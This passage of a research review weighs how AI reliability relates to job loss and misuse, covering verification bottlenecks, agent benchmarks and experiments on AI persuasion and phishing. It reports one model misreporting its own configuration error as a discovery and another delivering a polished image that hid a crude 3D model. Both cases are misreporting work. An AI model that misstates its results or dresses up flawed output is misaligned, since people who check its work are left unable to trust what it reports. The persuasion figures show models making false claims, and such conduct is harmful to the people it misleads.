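By the same arithmetic, the most careful firms should require the most reliable AI. Suppose that in a ten-step process, with one worker per step, an AI that preserves 80% of the value replaces a worker who preserves 99%. If the other nine workers also preserve 99%, the expected value falls from 90% of the maximum to 73%. If they preserve 80%, it falls only from 13% to 11%. Careful firms lose much more from an unreliable AI, so we should expect careless firms to adopt it first.

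Kremer also considers production in stages, where workers can spot a defective item and stop work on it. For example, one of Rembrandt's assistants would prepare the canvas, another would paint most of a figure, and Rembrandt would add the face and hands if the rest was good enough. The best workers come last because a mistake at the final stage destroys the most valuable inputs. An office where AI writes drafts and a senior person finishes them has the same structure.

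Kremer's model doesn't fit every kind of work. Jones, in *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector*, adds "foolproof" jobs, in which two mediocre workers do provide the same effective labour as one excellent worker. Sending scam messages is an example, because a thousand mediocre messages can replace ten brilliant ones.

Retries can also make O-ring work closer to foolproof work. Suppose a system succeeds at each step 90% of the time, detects any failure immediately, and can try each step up to three times. It then has a 99.9% chance of getting through each step, and its chance of completing a hundred steps rises from about 1 in 38,000 without retries to about 90%. This is realistic in software, where a program can run tests after every change. It is much less realistic for a hacker whose first mistake alerts the defenders, or for somebody planning a coup. An attacker who would go to prison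 for failing has a large *L* and needs about as much reliability as the insurance office does.

An attacker who doesn't care which target they compromise can also start again elsewhere. A hundred-step operation with a 37% chance of success has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once against five separate targets. Misuse that is easy to repeat needs little reliability, but long operations need a great deal unless someone can easily retry the steps or change the target.

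### When errors have a common cause

All these calculations assume that each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others. In practice, attempts often fail for the same reason. A model has the same gaps in its knowledge each time it runs, and a bank that blocks a fraudster's account stops every later payment to it.

Repeated attempts help an attacker less when they can all fail for the same reason. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a target's spam filter blocks all of an attacker's messages, and that otherwise each message has a 2% chance of working. Each message then has a 1% chance overall, but sending 500 gives only about a 50% chance of at least one success, compared with 99.3% if each message had an independent 1% chance.

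For long operations, the effect is reversed. Suppose a system fails at everything on one day in a hundred and works perfectly on the others. Each step still has a 99% chance of success on average, but a hundred-step operation carried out in one day succeeds 99% of the time, instead of the 37% expected if steps failed independently.

An attacker who can easily see which attempts worked may therefore even prefer an inconsistent agent, such as Agent B in the earlier comparison. Agent B has a 50% chance of success on every attempt, so it will complete 99.9% of tasks within ten attempts, while Agent A, which solves the same half every time, will still be at 50%.

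### Jobs can go before the system is dependable

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) shows why a worker's job may not be safe even while AI fails at much of the work. In the paper's model, a firm can have AI carry out several consecutive steps and have a person check only the final result. If the result is wrong, the AI runs the whole chain again. The expected human time is the time one check takes divided by the probability that the whole chain succeeds.

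In one example, three steps take a person 25, 6 and 8 units of time, and the AI succeeds at them 95%, 30% and 90% of the time. If the firm decides about each step separately, it gives only the last one to the AI, and the work takes 35.4 units of human time. It doesn't give the AI the middle step because checking attempts until one was right would take 11.7 units, compared with 6 to do the step by hand. But the firm can also have the AI do all three steps in a chain and check only the final result, which takes 4 units per attempt. The chain succeeds only 26% of the time, so the person has to check about four attempts. That takes 15.6 units in total, 56% less human time than when the firm decides about each step separately.

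The example assumes that a final check reveals mistakes from every earlier step and that errors vary from one run to the next. If the AI misread the data the same way each time, repeating the chain would not help. Still, people can lose work to AI at a much lower level of reliability than it would need to work unsupervised. Demirer and colleagues also show that, with the rest of the workflow held fixed, greater reliability can only add to the steps that AI carries out. The number of steps can jump suddenly, because a small improvement may make a much longer chain worthwhile.

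Kremer's multiplication can also work in employees' favour. David Autor argued in 2015 that making some steps more reliable raises the value of the remaining human ones (quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work*, 2022). *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) builds this into a model where a worker divides a fixed amount of time among tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend longer on the others and do them better, so labour income can rise while automation is partial. Estimates that only add up the tasks AI could do in a job will overstate the losses.

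Whether this helps workers as a group depends on demand. In Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent*, a lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents has more time for strategy, which improves the service. But if AI takes over 90% of the work and the remaining tenth takes as long as before, a law firm needs ten times as many cases to keep its lawyers busy. Cheaper and better legal advice would attract new clients, though perhaps not that many. Gans also points out that lawyers might do more on each case. The outcome will vary between occupations and can't be predicted from AI's reliability alone.

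### "So-so" automation

The economist Daron Acemoglu worries about AI that is only just good enough to replace people. Bloomberg's *How ‘Meh’ AI Could Cost Companies More Than It Saves* (2025) describes his fear of this "so-so automation", such as self-checkout kiosks and automated phone menus. Companies can use such tools to cut jobs without getting much more productive.

Suppose a call to a help line costs a company $6 when a person answers it and $5.90 when an AI does, including the cost of complaints. The company saves ten cents a call by switching, and the person loses all the work. If the AI cost $1 a call, the person would lose just as much, but the company would save $5. It could cut its prices, or its owners could spend the money, and either would create some demand for labour elsewhere.

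*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) distinguishes the displacement effect, in which machines take over people's tasks, from the reinstatement effect, in which new tasks create work for people. It attributes slower US employment growth over three decades to faster displacement, weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. A so-so system displaces workers with almost no productivity gain to offset the loss. Acemoglu thinks large gains appear only when machines do the work significantly more cheaply or better than people (Fortune, 2026).

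An employer will switch to an AI system as soon as it is slightly cheaper than workers, even counting the cost of its errors, so it is hard to treat reliability as a precondition for job losses. A mediocre system may be the worst kind for workers overall. Better systems will displace more people, but they also create more wealth that could compensate them, provided there is a way to get it to them.

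*Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu's productivity estimates ignore improvements in work that machines already do, such as detecting credit card fraud. *What if everyone is wrong about what AI does?* notes that Acemoglu himself lists this possibility, with IT security and inventory control as examples. These improvements raise productivity without taking anyone's job, so a model in which a machine competes with a worker for one task leaves them out. The so-so stage may also be short. A company that saves ten cents a call this year might save $3 next year with better AI, though an employee dismissed this year would have lost the job either way.

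### When somebody else pays for the mistake

The insurance office checked its claims because it bore the full $990 loss from each error. Suppose instead that it refunds only a $10 fee and the customer bears the other $980. The office's *L* is then $10, so unchecked use is profitable once *p* exceeds 50%, and the office makes more by dropping its checks than by keeping them once *p* exceeds 80%.

At 90% reliability, the office makes $8 per claim without checking and $7 with checking. It will stop checking to gain a dollar per claim, and its customers will lose $98 per claim on average. At 79%, it would have kept the employee, who would have caught the errors. When reliability improves from 79% to 90%, the employee loses their job and the customers end up far worse off.

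Customers who noticed an error would complain, sue or go elsewhere, which would shift some of the loss back to the office. These responses work poorly when an error takes years to discover or when the victim never dealt with the office.

The same thing can happen inside an organisation. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models an employee who decides whether to do a task without AI, delegate it to AI, or delegate it and check the result. In one set of illustrative values, the employee gets the task right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. A success is worth 8 to the employee and 14 to the institution, and they lose 6 and 12 respectively from a failure. The institution also bears 30% of the employee's cost of effort.

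Suppose an AI is right 65% of the time, an employee can't spot its errors, and the effort of doing the task by hand lowers the employee's payoff by 2. The employee gets 2.5 on average from working by hand and 3.1 from passing on the AI's answer unread, so the employee passes it on, without being lazy or overestimating the AI. The institution then gets 4.9, when it would have got 6.9 from work done by hand. If the AI were right only 60% of the time, passing on its answers would give the employee 2.4, and the employee would work by hand. The improvement from 60% to 65% therefore makes the institution worse off, and its payoff doesn't return to 6.9 until the AI is right about 73% of the time.

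An institution with better incentives or better-trained checkers could avoid the loss. Still, in both examples, the harm occurs because the system has become reliable enough to tempt someone who doesn't suffer the full consequences of its errors.

### Checking as the bottleneck

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) extend this reasoning to the whole economy. They argue that computing power keeps making work cheaper to automate, while checking that work depends on experienced people, whose time is limited. More and more tasks will therefore be cheap for AI to do but too expensive for people to verify. They call this the "runaway risk zone". Firms will use AI for these tasks anyway if they expect other people to bear most of the losses, and the output will look like ordinary production until the errors surface.

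They expect the number of people who can check AI's work to shrink as well. People learn to spot mistakes by doing junior work, which AI is taking over. Experts who correct an AI's output also produce training data that helps the next system replace them.

A second AI can check the first, but it helps less if the two share blind spots. Suppose the insurance office bears the full $990 again, its system is wrong 5% of the time, and a second AI catches nine errors in ten. The office makes about $4.50 per claim with no human checking. If shared blind spots mean the second AI catches only half the errors, the office loses about $15 per claim. Catalini and colleagues think that shared blind spots will make AI checking dangerous, but in their model they simply assume that the penalty for correlated errors is large. Its actual size would depend on how different the two systems are and on what information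 the checker has.

The cost formula is also open to objection. Catalini and colleagues multiply an expert's wage by the time it takes for the truth to emerge, then divide by the expert's experience. With a wage of $100 an hour and experience set to 1, verifying an investment that takes five working years (10,000 hours) to prove itself would cost about $1 million, but no expert spends that long checking one investment. Catalini and colleagues reply that somebody remains liable for all that time. That liability is a real cost, but it needn't grow in proportion to the expert's wage.

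The claim that human checking will remain the bottleneck is also partly circular. When a program can do a check, such as running a test on software, Catalini and colleagues reclassify that check as execution, so whatever they still count as verification is hard to automate by definition. How much of today's checking will stay in that category is an empirical question.

*Execution and Evaluation* (2026) offers a more flexible version, in which machines can do some of the checking. If machines can check 20% of the output, and people have time to check half of the rest, 60% gets checked. If AI then doubles the output and the number of people stays the same, the share checked falls to 40%. To keep it at 60%, machines would have to do nearly half of the checking. Unchecked output isn't necessarily wrong, as the paper points out, so a falling share doesn't by itself show that errors are rising.

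*NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on discovery by AI, likewise finds that when checking ideas costs far more than generating them, the rate of discovery depends mostly on the capacity to check. *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) puts more emphasis on human judgment, including the ability to recognise what is worth starting or improving. Catalini and colleagues reply that AI agents will increasingly acquire this judgment too. If Agrawal and colleagues are right, people could keep valuable work even after checking became cheap.

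Catalini told MIT Sloan that limiting AI to assisting workers is unlikely to last, because competition pushes firms to go further. Legal liability would leave firms free to automate but make them pay for the harm that results. If the insurance office had to cover the full $990 again, it would go back to having an employee check its claims until the system was right about 99.8% of the time. Liability does much less to deter fraud, because victims usually can't find the fraudster to sue.

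## Controlled tests of reliability and of paid work

The invented insurance office could stop checking its AI's work at about 99.8% reliability. Several research groups have measured how close real systems come to working unsupervised, on tasks from airline refunds to jewellery design. If a social harm can't begin until systems are reliable, these measurements should give some idea of how far off it is.

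### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into four dimensions, which they took from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people.

| Dimension | What the twelve metrics cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs end the same way, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and cost about the same |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives tool failures, changes of data format and rewordings of the request |
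| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a score that combines the two |
| Safety | How often an agent breaks its operating rules, and how serious the breaches are |

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026, using two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline and can issue refunds and change bookings. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's original 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the remaining 26.

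Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers also gave it five rewordings of each task, made its tools fail with a probability of 20%, changed the format of its data, and asked it afterwards how confident it was.

If an agent solves a task in four of its five runs, its success rate *p* is 0.8 and its outcome consistency on that task is (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.6² = 0.36. Five successes or five failures would score 1, and three successes would score 0.04. A single failure in five runs therefore lowers the score by almost two thirds. This large drop is reasonable because a business that handles the same request every day needs an agent to succeed many times in a row, and an agent with an 80% chance of success on each run has only a 33% chance of succeeding five times in a row.

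Under this formula, an agent's consistency score can fall as the agent improves. If an agent goes from failing a task every time to solving it in four runs out of five, its score drops from 1 to 0.36, although any user would prefer the newer version. Some of the slow progress in consistency may therefore come from tasks that models have learned to solve only some of the time. With only five runs, luck also affects the score. An agent with an even chance of success on every run would score 0.2 on average instead of 0, because it would sometimes get the same result in four or five runs by chance.

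### What improved in two years

Overall reliability rose slightly, mostly on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Outcome consistency was low for every model. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because large models have more ways to attempt a task. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit.

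The agents coped well with broken tools and rearranged data, but some models did noticeably worse when a request was reworded without changing its meaning. The newest models broke fewer operating rules. Their most common breach was charging or refunding the wrong amount, and serious breaches were rare.

The results on confidence matter most for how much work checking takes. Newer models are better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence is closer to their actual success rate. But good calibration doesn't necessarily help a checker find the errors. Rabanser and colleagues compare two agents that review software. One gives 70% confidence every time, while the other gives 95% when it is right and 30% when it is wrong. If both are right in 70 reviews out of 100, the first is perfectly calibrated, but a checker can't use its confidence to tell which 30 reviews are wrong. The second is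 less well calibrated, since it is always right at 95% and never right at 30%, but a checker could find every mistake by reading only the 30 reviews marked 30%.

The combined measure, called the Brier score, is 1 minus the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the result (1 for a success, 0 for a failure). The first agent scores 0.79 and the second 0.97.

Models' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, which researchers call discrimination, generally improved on τ-bench. It didn't improve noticeably on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Better discrimination could save employers more money than a few extra points of accuracy would, because people would have less to check.

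The safety score also needs careful interpretation because it combines the frequency and severity of breaches. It is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a breach and the average severity of those breaches, with minor breaches counted as 0.25, medium ones as 0.5 and serious ones as 1. An agent with a medium breach in 10% of tasks and an agent with a serious breach in 5% both score 0.95, although a bank might accept the first and refuse the second.

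These results come from two benchmarks, each run with a single agent program. On τ-bench, one task makes up almost 4% of the result. An AI judged the breaches, and it can make mistakes. The researchers set the models' deliberate randomness to zero where they could, which may have made the agents look more consistent than they are in ordinary use. They left out deliberate attacks, so a good score doesn't show that an agent can resist them. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are older than today's leading models.

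### Whether capability makes reliability redundant

One objection is that models will become reliable as they become more accurate. A model that is always right is also perfectly consistent, and it can justifiably be completely confident.

The consistency formula partly supports this. For a given average accuracy *m*, consistency is lowest, at (2*m* − 1)², when every task has the same chance of success. It is higher whenever the chances differ between tasks.

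| Average accuracy | Lowest possible consistency |
|---|---|
| 75% | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.64 |
| 95% | 0.81 |
| 99% | 0.96 |

An agent that is 75% accurate could be almost entirely predictable or close to random, but one that is 99% accurate has to be consistent. Greater capability therefore eventually produces consistency, even if nobody works on consistency itself.

Rabanser and colleagues reply that this is true only near perfect accuracy, that current models are far from it on realistic tests, and that researchers keep writing harder tests as models improve. The last point is less persuasive for an employer. If an office settles the same kinds of claim every year, accuracy on those claims may reach 99% while researchers move on to harder problems.

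But a highly accurate agent can still be unreliable. It can be right 99% of the time on requests worded one way and do much worse when they are worded differently. The 1% it gets wrong could be misnamed folders or deleted databases, and its accuracy would be the same.

### Freelance projects

Benchmark accuracy also doesn't show whether anybody would pay for the work. To find out, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, collected 240 projects that professionals, mostly freelancers on Upwork, had already completed. The projects include product design, architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The median completion time was 11.5 hours, and the median cost was $200. The averages are much higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because a few projects were very large.

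An AI agent gets the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work. Human evaluators then compare that work with the professional's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Evaluators agreed with each other more than 94% of the time.

In October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six of 240 projects. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2.

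Better models explain only part of the increase. The Center also gave the new agents a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second AI that criticised each draft until it approved it or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, whose maker charges more. Whether the agent or its tools improved makes no difference to a freelancer facing competition, but it matters to anyone using the index to measure progress between models.

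Even a 15.8% success rate could save money for a client who tries the AI first and hires a person when it fails. If the AI does equally well on cheap and expensive projects, the client saves about $100 on an average project (15.8% of $633) and about $32 on a $200 one, minus the cost of the attempt and of checking the result. An attempt that used Fable 5's whole $150 budget would lose money in both cases, but a $20 attempt could be worthwhile if the client could reject bad work at a glance.

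A quick look at the work often doesn't reveal its flaws. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom and delivered it with a crude 3D model that looked nothing like the picture. A client would have had to open the model to notice the mismatch.

The Center tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge, which it tuned until it matched human verdicts on earlier models. But the judge was far too generous to newer models, passing 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, when people had passed 6.3%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, when people had passed 8.3%. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order. The Center thinks the judge erred because judging this work requires the same skill with professional software that the AI workers lack. This is a real case of the shared blind spots that worry Catalini and colleagues, although the judge's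 errors might shrink as models get better at using the software.

### Tasks measured in human hours

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert takes to do it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. The horizon does not measure how long the AI works, and the AI usually finishes several times faster than a person.

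To calculate an agent's horizon, METR has it attempt more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, six times each. METR then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from how long a task takes a human. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the predicted chance of success is 50% and 80%. METR (2026) gives the horizon for any success rate *p* as *h*(1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*), where *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

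A model's time horizon depends heavily on the required success rate. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes, according to METR results reported in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Putting those two numbers into the formula gives a *β* of about 0.8 and a 99% horizon of about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. The half-minute figure is therefore only an illustration, but it shows that a 50% horizon of two hours would mean little to an office that needs a 99% success rate.

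METR expects horizons at high success rates to grow about as fast as those at lower rates, because the 50% and 80% trends are so similar. If so, an employer who needs 99% success is waiting only for several more doublings of the same trend. Going from half a minute to two hours would take about eight doublings, or less than three years at one doubling every four months.

Recent models have much longer horizons. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours for 50% success, and METR put it at about one hour for 80%. In November 2026, METR published a new version of the test with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length has been doubling every 3.6 months. The work-week figure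 is presumably for 50% success, METR's usual standard. If the gap between the two standards is as wide as it was for Opus 4.6, GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon would be about three hours.

The long horizons are uncertain. Cotra, who works at METR, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 and doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally. METR (2026) had enlarged the test behind that estimate to 228 tasks, but only 31 of them took a person eight hours or more, and METR considered any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. In the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

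METR's trend is more robust than the individual time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with more realistic assumptions about how long people take to complete tasks. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The horizons rose by 28% to 47% when the analysis counted failed human attempts, and a consistent error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

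However, some doublings of the time horizon may be harder to achieve than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This may be why models moved quickly through the early part of METR's chart.

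A model with a 50% success rate can still be consistent on most tasks. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. By Rabanser and colleagues' formula, its consistency on those tasks would be at least 0.67, even if it had only a 50% chance of success on each attempt at the mixed third. As with Agent A, a firm could delegate the tasks GPT-5 always completed long before its average success rate looked good.

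### From clean tasks to messy ones

METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can usually score the result. METR warns that most jobs also involve other people, goals that nobody has written down, and knowledge built up over months. A two-hour METR task is closer to what a new contractor could do in two hours than to what an experienced employee could.

The Center for AI Safety found that agents did no worse on freelance projects that took people longer, so a time horizon is not a meaningful measure of their ability at this work. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art or coding that would take a person hours, but they can't transcribe music or playtest a fast video game, which a skilled person can do quickly. A week-long horizon in software is therefore little help in predicting how AI will affect a freelance musician next year.

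Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the few tasks in METR's new test that require judgment. In one, models had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of the designs useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One explanation is that developers train models by rewarding correct answers. This is easier in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers, than in choosing a research project, where it may take a year to learn whether the choice was good.

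*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that there is a very large gap between METR-style estimates of AI time horizons and figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use in their own research. At 80% success, the estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison isn't quite fair to METR, because Naam inferred the estimates from a general capability index instead of using METR's measurements, and because the companies were measuring different work. But even if these ratios are five times too large, a model with an estimated horizon of a full working day would manage only about an hour of the companies' own research at the same success rate.

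Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, ran a smaller test of the same problem on its staff's regular work, including graphic design, data analysis and planning research. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) scored the models' output against the standards Epoch applies to its employees. In October 2026, the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, short of the 100% at which Epoch would hand a task over to them.

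A score of 65% doesn't mean that the AI did 65% of the job, because the requirements it met may have been the easy ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of other models' output too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important discovery about the models, and an employee who accepted that report would have been worse off than with no report.

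Epoch repeated the exercise in November with Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none met the employee standard, though Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch's index of general capability.

Epoch's results slightly understate how well AI does the institute's work, because Epoch removes tasks that AI has mastered. It dropped a basic charting task once Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and now partly automates that step. If Epoch continues to do this, models could keep failing its test for years while taking over more and more of the work. A single institute's tasks are also a small sample, and people who study AI for a living may be unusually good at noticing its mistakes.

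### No natural minimum standard

None of these results marks a level at which general systems become reliable enough. METR's curve falls smoothly as tasks get longer, and 50% and 80% are just convenient points on it. Rabanser and colleagues also found that scores rise gradually, and they suggest that organisations set their own thresholds to suit the job before moving an agent from a trial to real use. For example, a program that helps to release software should do the same thing every time, whereas a brainstorming tool needs to vary its output.

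The closest thing to a natural threshold is the point at which a client accepts the work or an employer stops correcting it, but that point differs by task. Fable 5 reaches it on 38 of 240 freelance projects. Epoch began to automate its charts when the model got them right "most of the time", which is far below 99.8%, presumably because a bad chart is easy to spot.

A minimum standard for general systems as a whole would need a rule for combining results across tasks. An average could hide a dangerous weakness. In *The Checking Problem*, for example, a model did well across an office's workflows but badly at reconciling accounts. Requiring good results on every task would avoid this, but then failure at an unrelated task, such as transcribing music, could keep a system below the standard for years after it had put thousands of illustrators out of work.

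Soares's supporters can answer that most standards are conventions, and that a conventional target, such as one catastrophic error per billion flight hours for aircraft, is still useful. That is a good defence of having a standard, and regulators could choose one for AI. But it doesn't support the dependence claim, which requires the harms to begin at about the level where somebody sets the standard. Employers and criminals will start using a system when it is profitable, whatever level the regulator has chosen.

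Rabanser and colleagues also warn against treating a high score as permission to deploy. Developers could optimise for the metrics without fixing the underlying faults. A reliable agent can still be misaligned, so passing a reliability test wouldn't settle the control problem Soares had in mind.

### What the tests leave out about adoption

The share of freelancers who lose work could be higher or lower than the 15.8% automation rate. The index counts a project as a failure if the AI's version has any flaw that would stop a client from accepting it. If a designer can turn a flawed AI draft into acceptable work in three hours, on a project that used to take 11.5, the draft still scores zero even though it has removed almost three quarters of the human labour. Whether designers then take on more projects or clients hire fewer designers depends on demand, which the index doesn't measure.

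Users can also choose which tasks to give a model, while testers assign them. A firm that gives a model only the work it handles well will see better results than the benchmark suggests, and one that doesn't know the model's weaknesses may see worse. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required talking with a client, physical work or a long wait for results, so a high score wouldn't show that an AI could run a freelancer's whole business.

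Controlled tests don't include a company's old software, its lawyers or its customers' dislike of talking to machines. They also can't measure what managers believe about a system, so a firm may dismiss staff because of a system that would fail every test here, or ignore one that would pass.

Hong and colleagues suggest that AI's economic effects have lagged behind its benchmark scores because work that meets 65% of the requirements still needs a person to find and fix the rest. If that is the main obstacle, firms should automate each task soon after models can do it acceptably, as Epoch did with its charts. If the obstacle is habit, regulation or the cost of reorganising, firms will be slow to automate even the tasks that models already do well. Only records of what firms do can show which explanation is right, because the test scores are consistent with both.

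## Experiments on misuse

Old software, lawyers and wary customers can slow an employer in adopting AI. Criminals and propagandists face fewer of these obstacles, so experiments on misuse may be better than tests of paid work at predicting how people will use AI. A propagandist or an email fraudster loses little when the model gets something wrong, but somebody trying to make a virus or break into a network could lose weeks of work or get caught.

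### Persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 UK adults talked to one of 19 AI models. In the treatment groups, the model argued for a set position on a political issue. The control group had no persuasive conversation. On average, treatment moved participants' agreement with the position by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written. Between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

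When the researchers pushed the models to be more persuasive, accuracy usually fell. The most persuasive of eight strategies was telling the model to rely on facts and evidence, which moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. But with one version of GPT-4o, only 62% of the claims made under this strategy were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions moved opinion by an estimated 15.9 points. In those conversations the model made about 22 checkable claims, 30% of them inaccurate, or between six and seven false claims per conversation. The average conversation had 5.6 checkable claims, 16% of them inaccurate, or about one false claim.

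The false claims may have been a side effect. The number of claims predicted persuasion well, and after controlling for it, the researchers found no sign that inaccurate claims made the models more persuasive. Telling one model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive either, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Among models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way, the larger ones were both more accurate and more persuasive.

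Persuasion doesn't require a leading model either. Training an AI to pick the most persuasive of several draft replies raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, which matched a version of GPT-4o from August 2024.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, against people with strong incentives to win. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI beat 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 6.1), even though the debaters had chosen the issues and researched them in advance. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching.

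The AI seems to have been more persuasive because it made more claims. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims for 75%. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether listeners felt that their partner had lied or made things up.

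The AI also increased charitable donations. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21p over a control conversation, and professional canvassers raised it by 7p. But five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3), and after about four and a half months the researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations.

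A propagandist therefore doesn't need an accurate model. The model doesn't have to be dependable either, because a campaign can succeed on average even if no one knows which conversations worked. A political party that campaigns under its own name has more to lose from false claims than a covert operation does. Getting an audience may be the harder problem for both, since these volunteers chatted for a median of 14 minutes as part of a paid survey.

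Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, but these aren't necessarily more persuasive. In the 2025 experiments, two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues expected a tenfold increase in computing power to add only 1.6 points.

### Phishing

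Phishing emails are meant to trick people into clicking a link or giving away a password. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) tested personalised emails on human subjects. The click rate was 54% for emails written by AI alone, 54% for emails written by human experts, 56% for AI emails that a person could edit before sending, and 12% for control emails.

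Human checking made no large difference. The researchers noted which of the fully automated emails they would have liked to change, but all the automated emails together did as well as the experts' own. A small benefit from editing is still possible, because reliably telling 54% from 56% would take nearly 10,000 recipients per group.

A fraudster who needs only one person in an office to click may not need the better emails. At the control group's 12% click rate, there is a 92% chance that at least one of twenty recipients clicks, assuming they act independently. Better emails matter more when the target is one particular person, and AI makes them available to people who can't write them or pay an expert.

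The models in that experiment are now several generations old. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) is more recent, but it measures opinions instead of clicks. Participants found AI-written emails realistic and less suspicious than real phishing emails from an archive. This comparison may make the AI emails look better than they are, because an email usually ends up in such an archive after somebody has recognised it as phishing. Participants were less suspicious of emails that seemed more personal, so accurate facts about the recipient probably help. In political persuasion, by contrast, personal information added less than one point. But when a phishing email names the wrong employer, the sender usually loses only that email, so phishing can work despite errors too.

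### Biology on a screen and in the laboratory

Experiments in biology measure uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI system than without it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the word "uplift" because it implies an improvement, which the evidence doesn't always support. Two experiments with models from mid-2025 support this caution.

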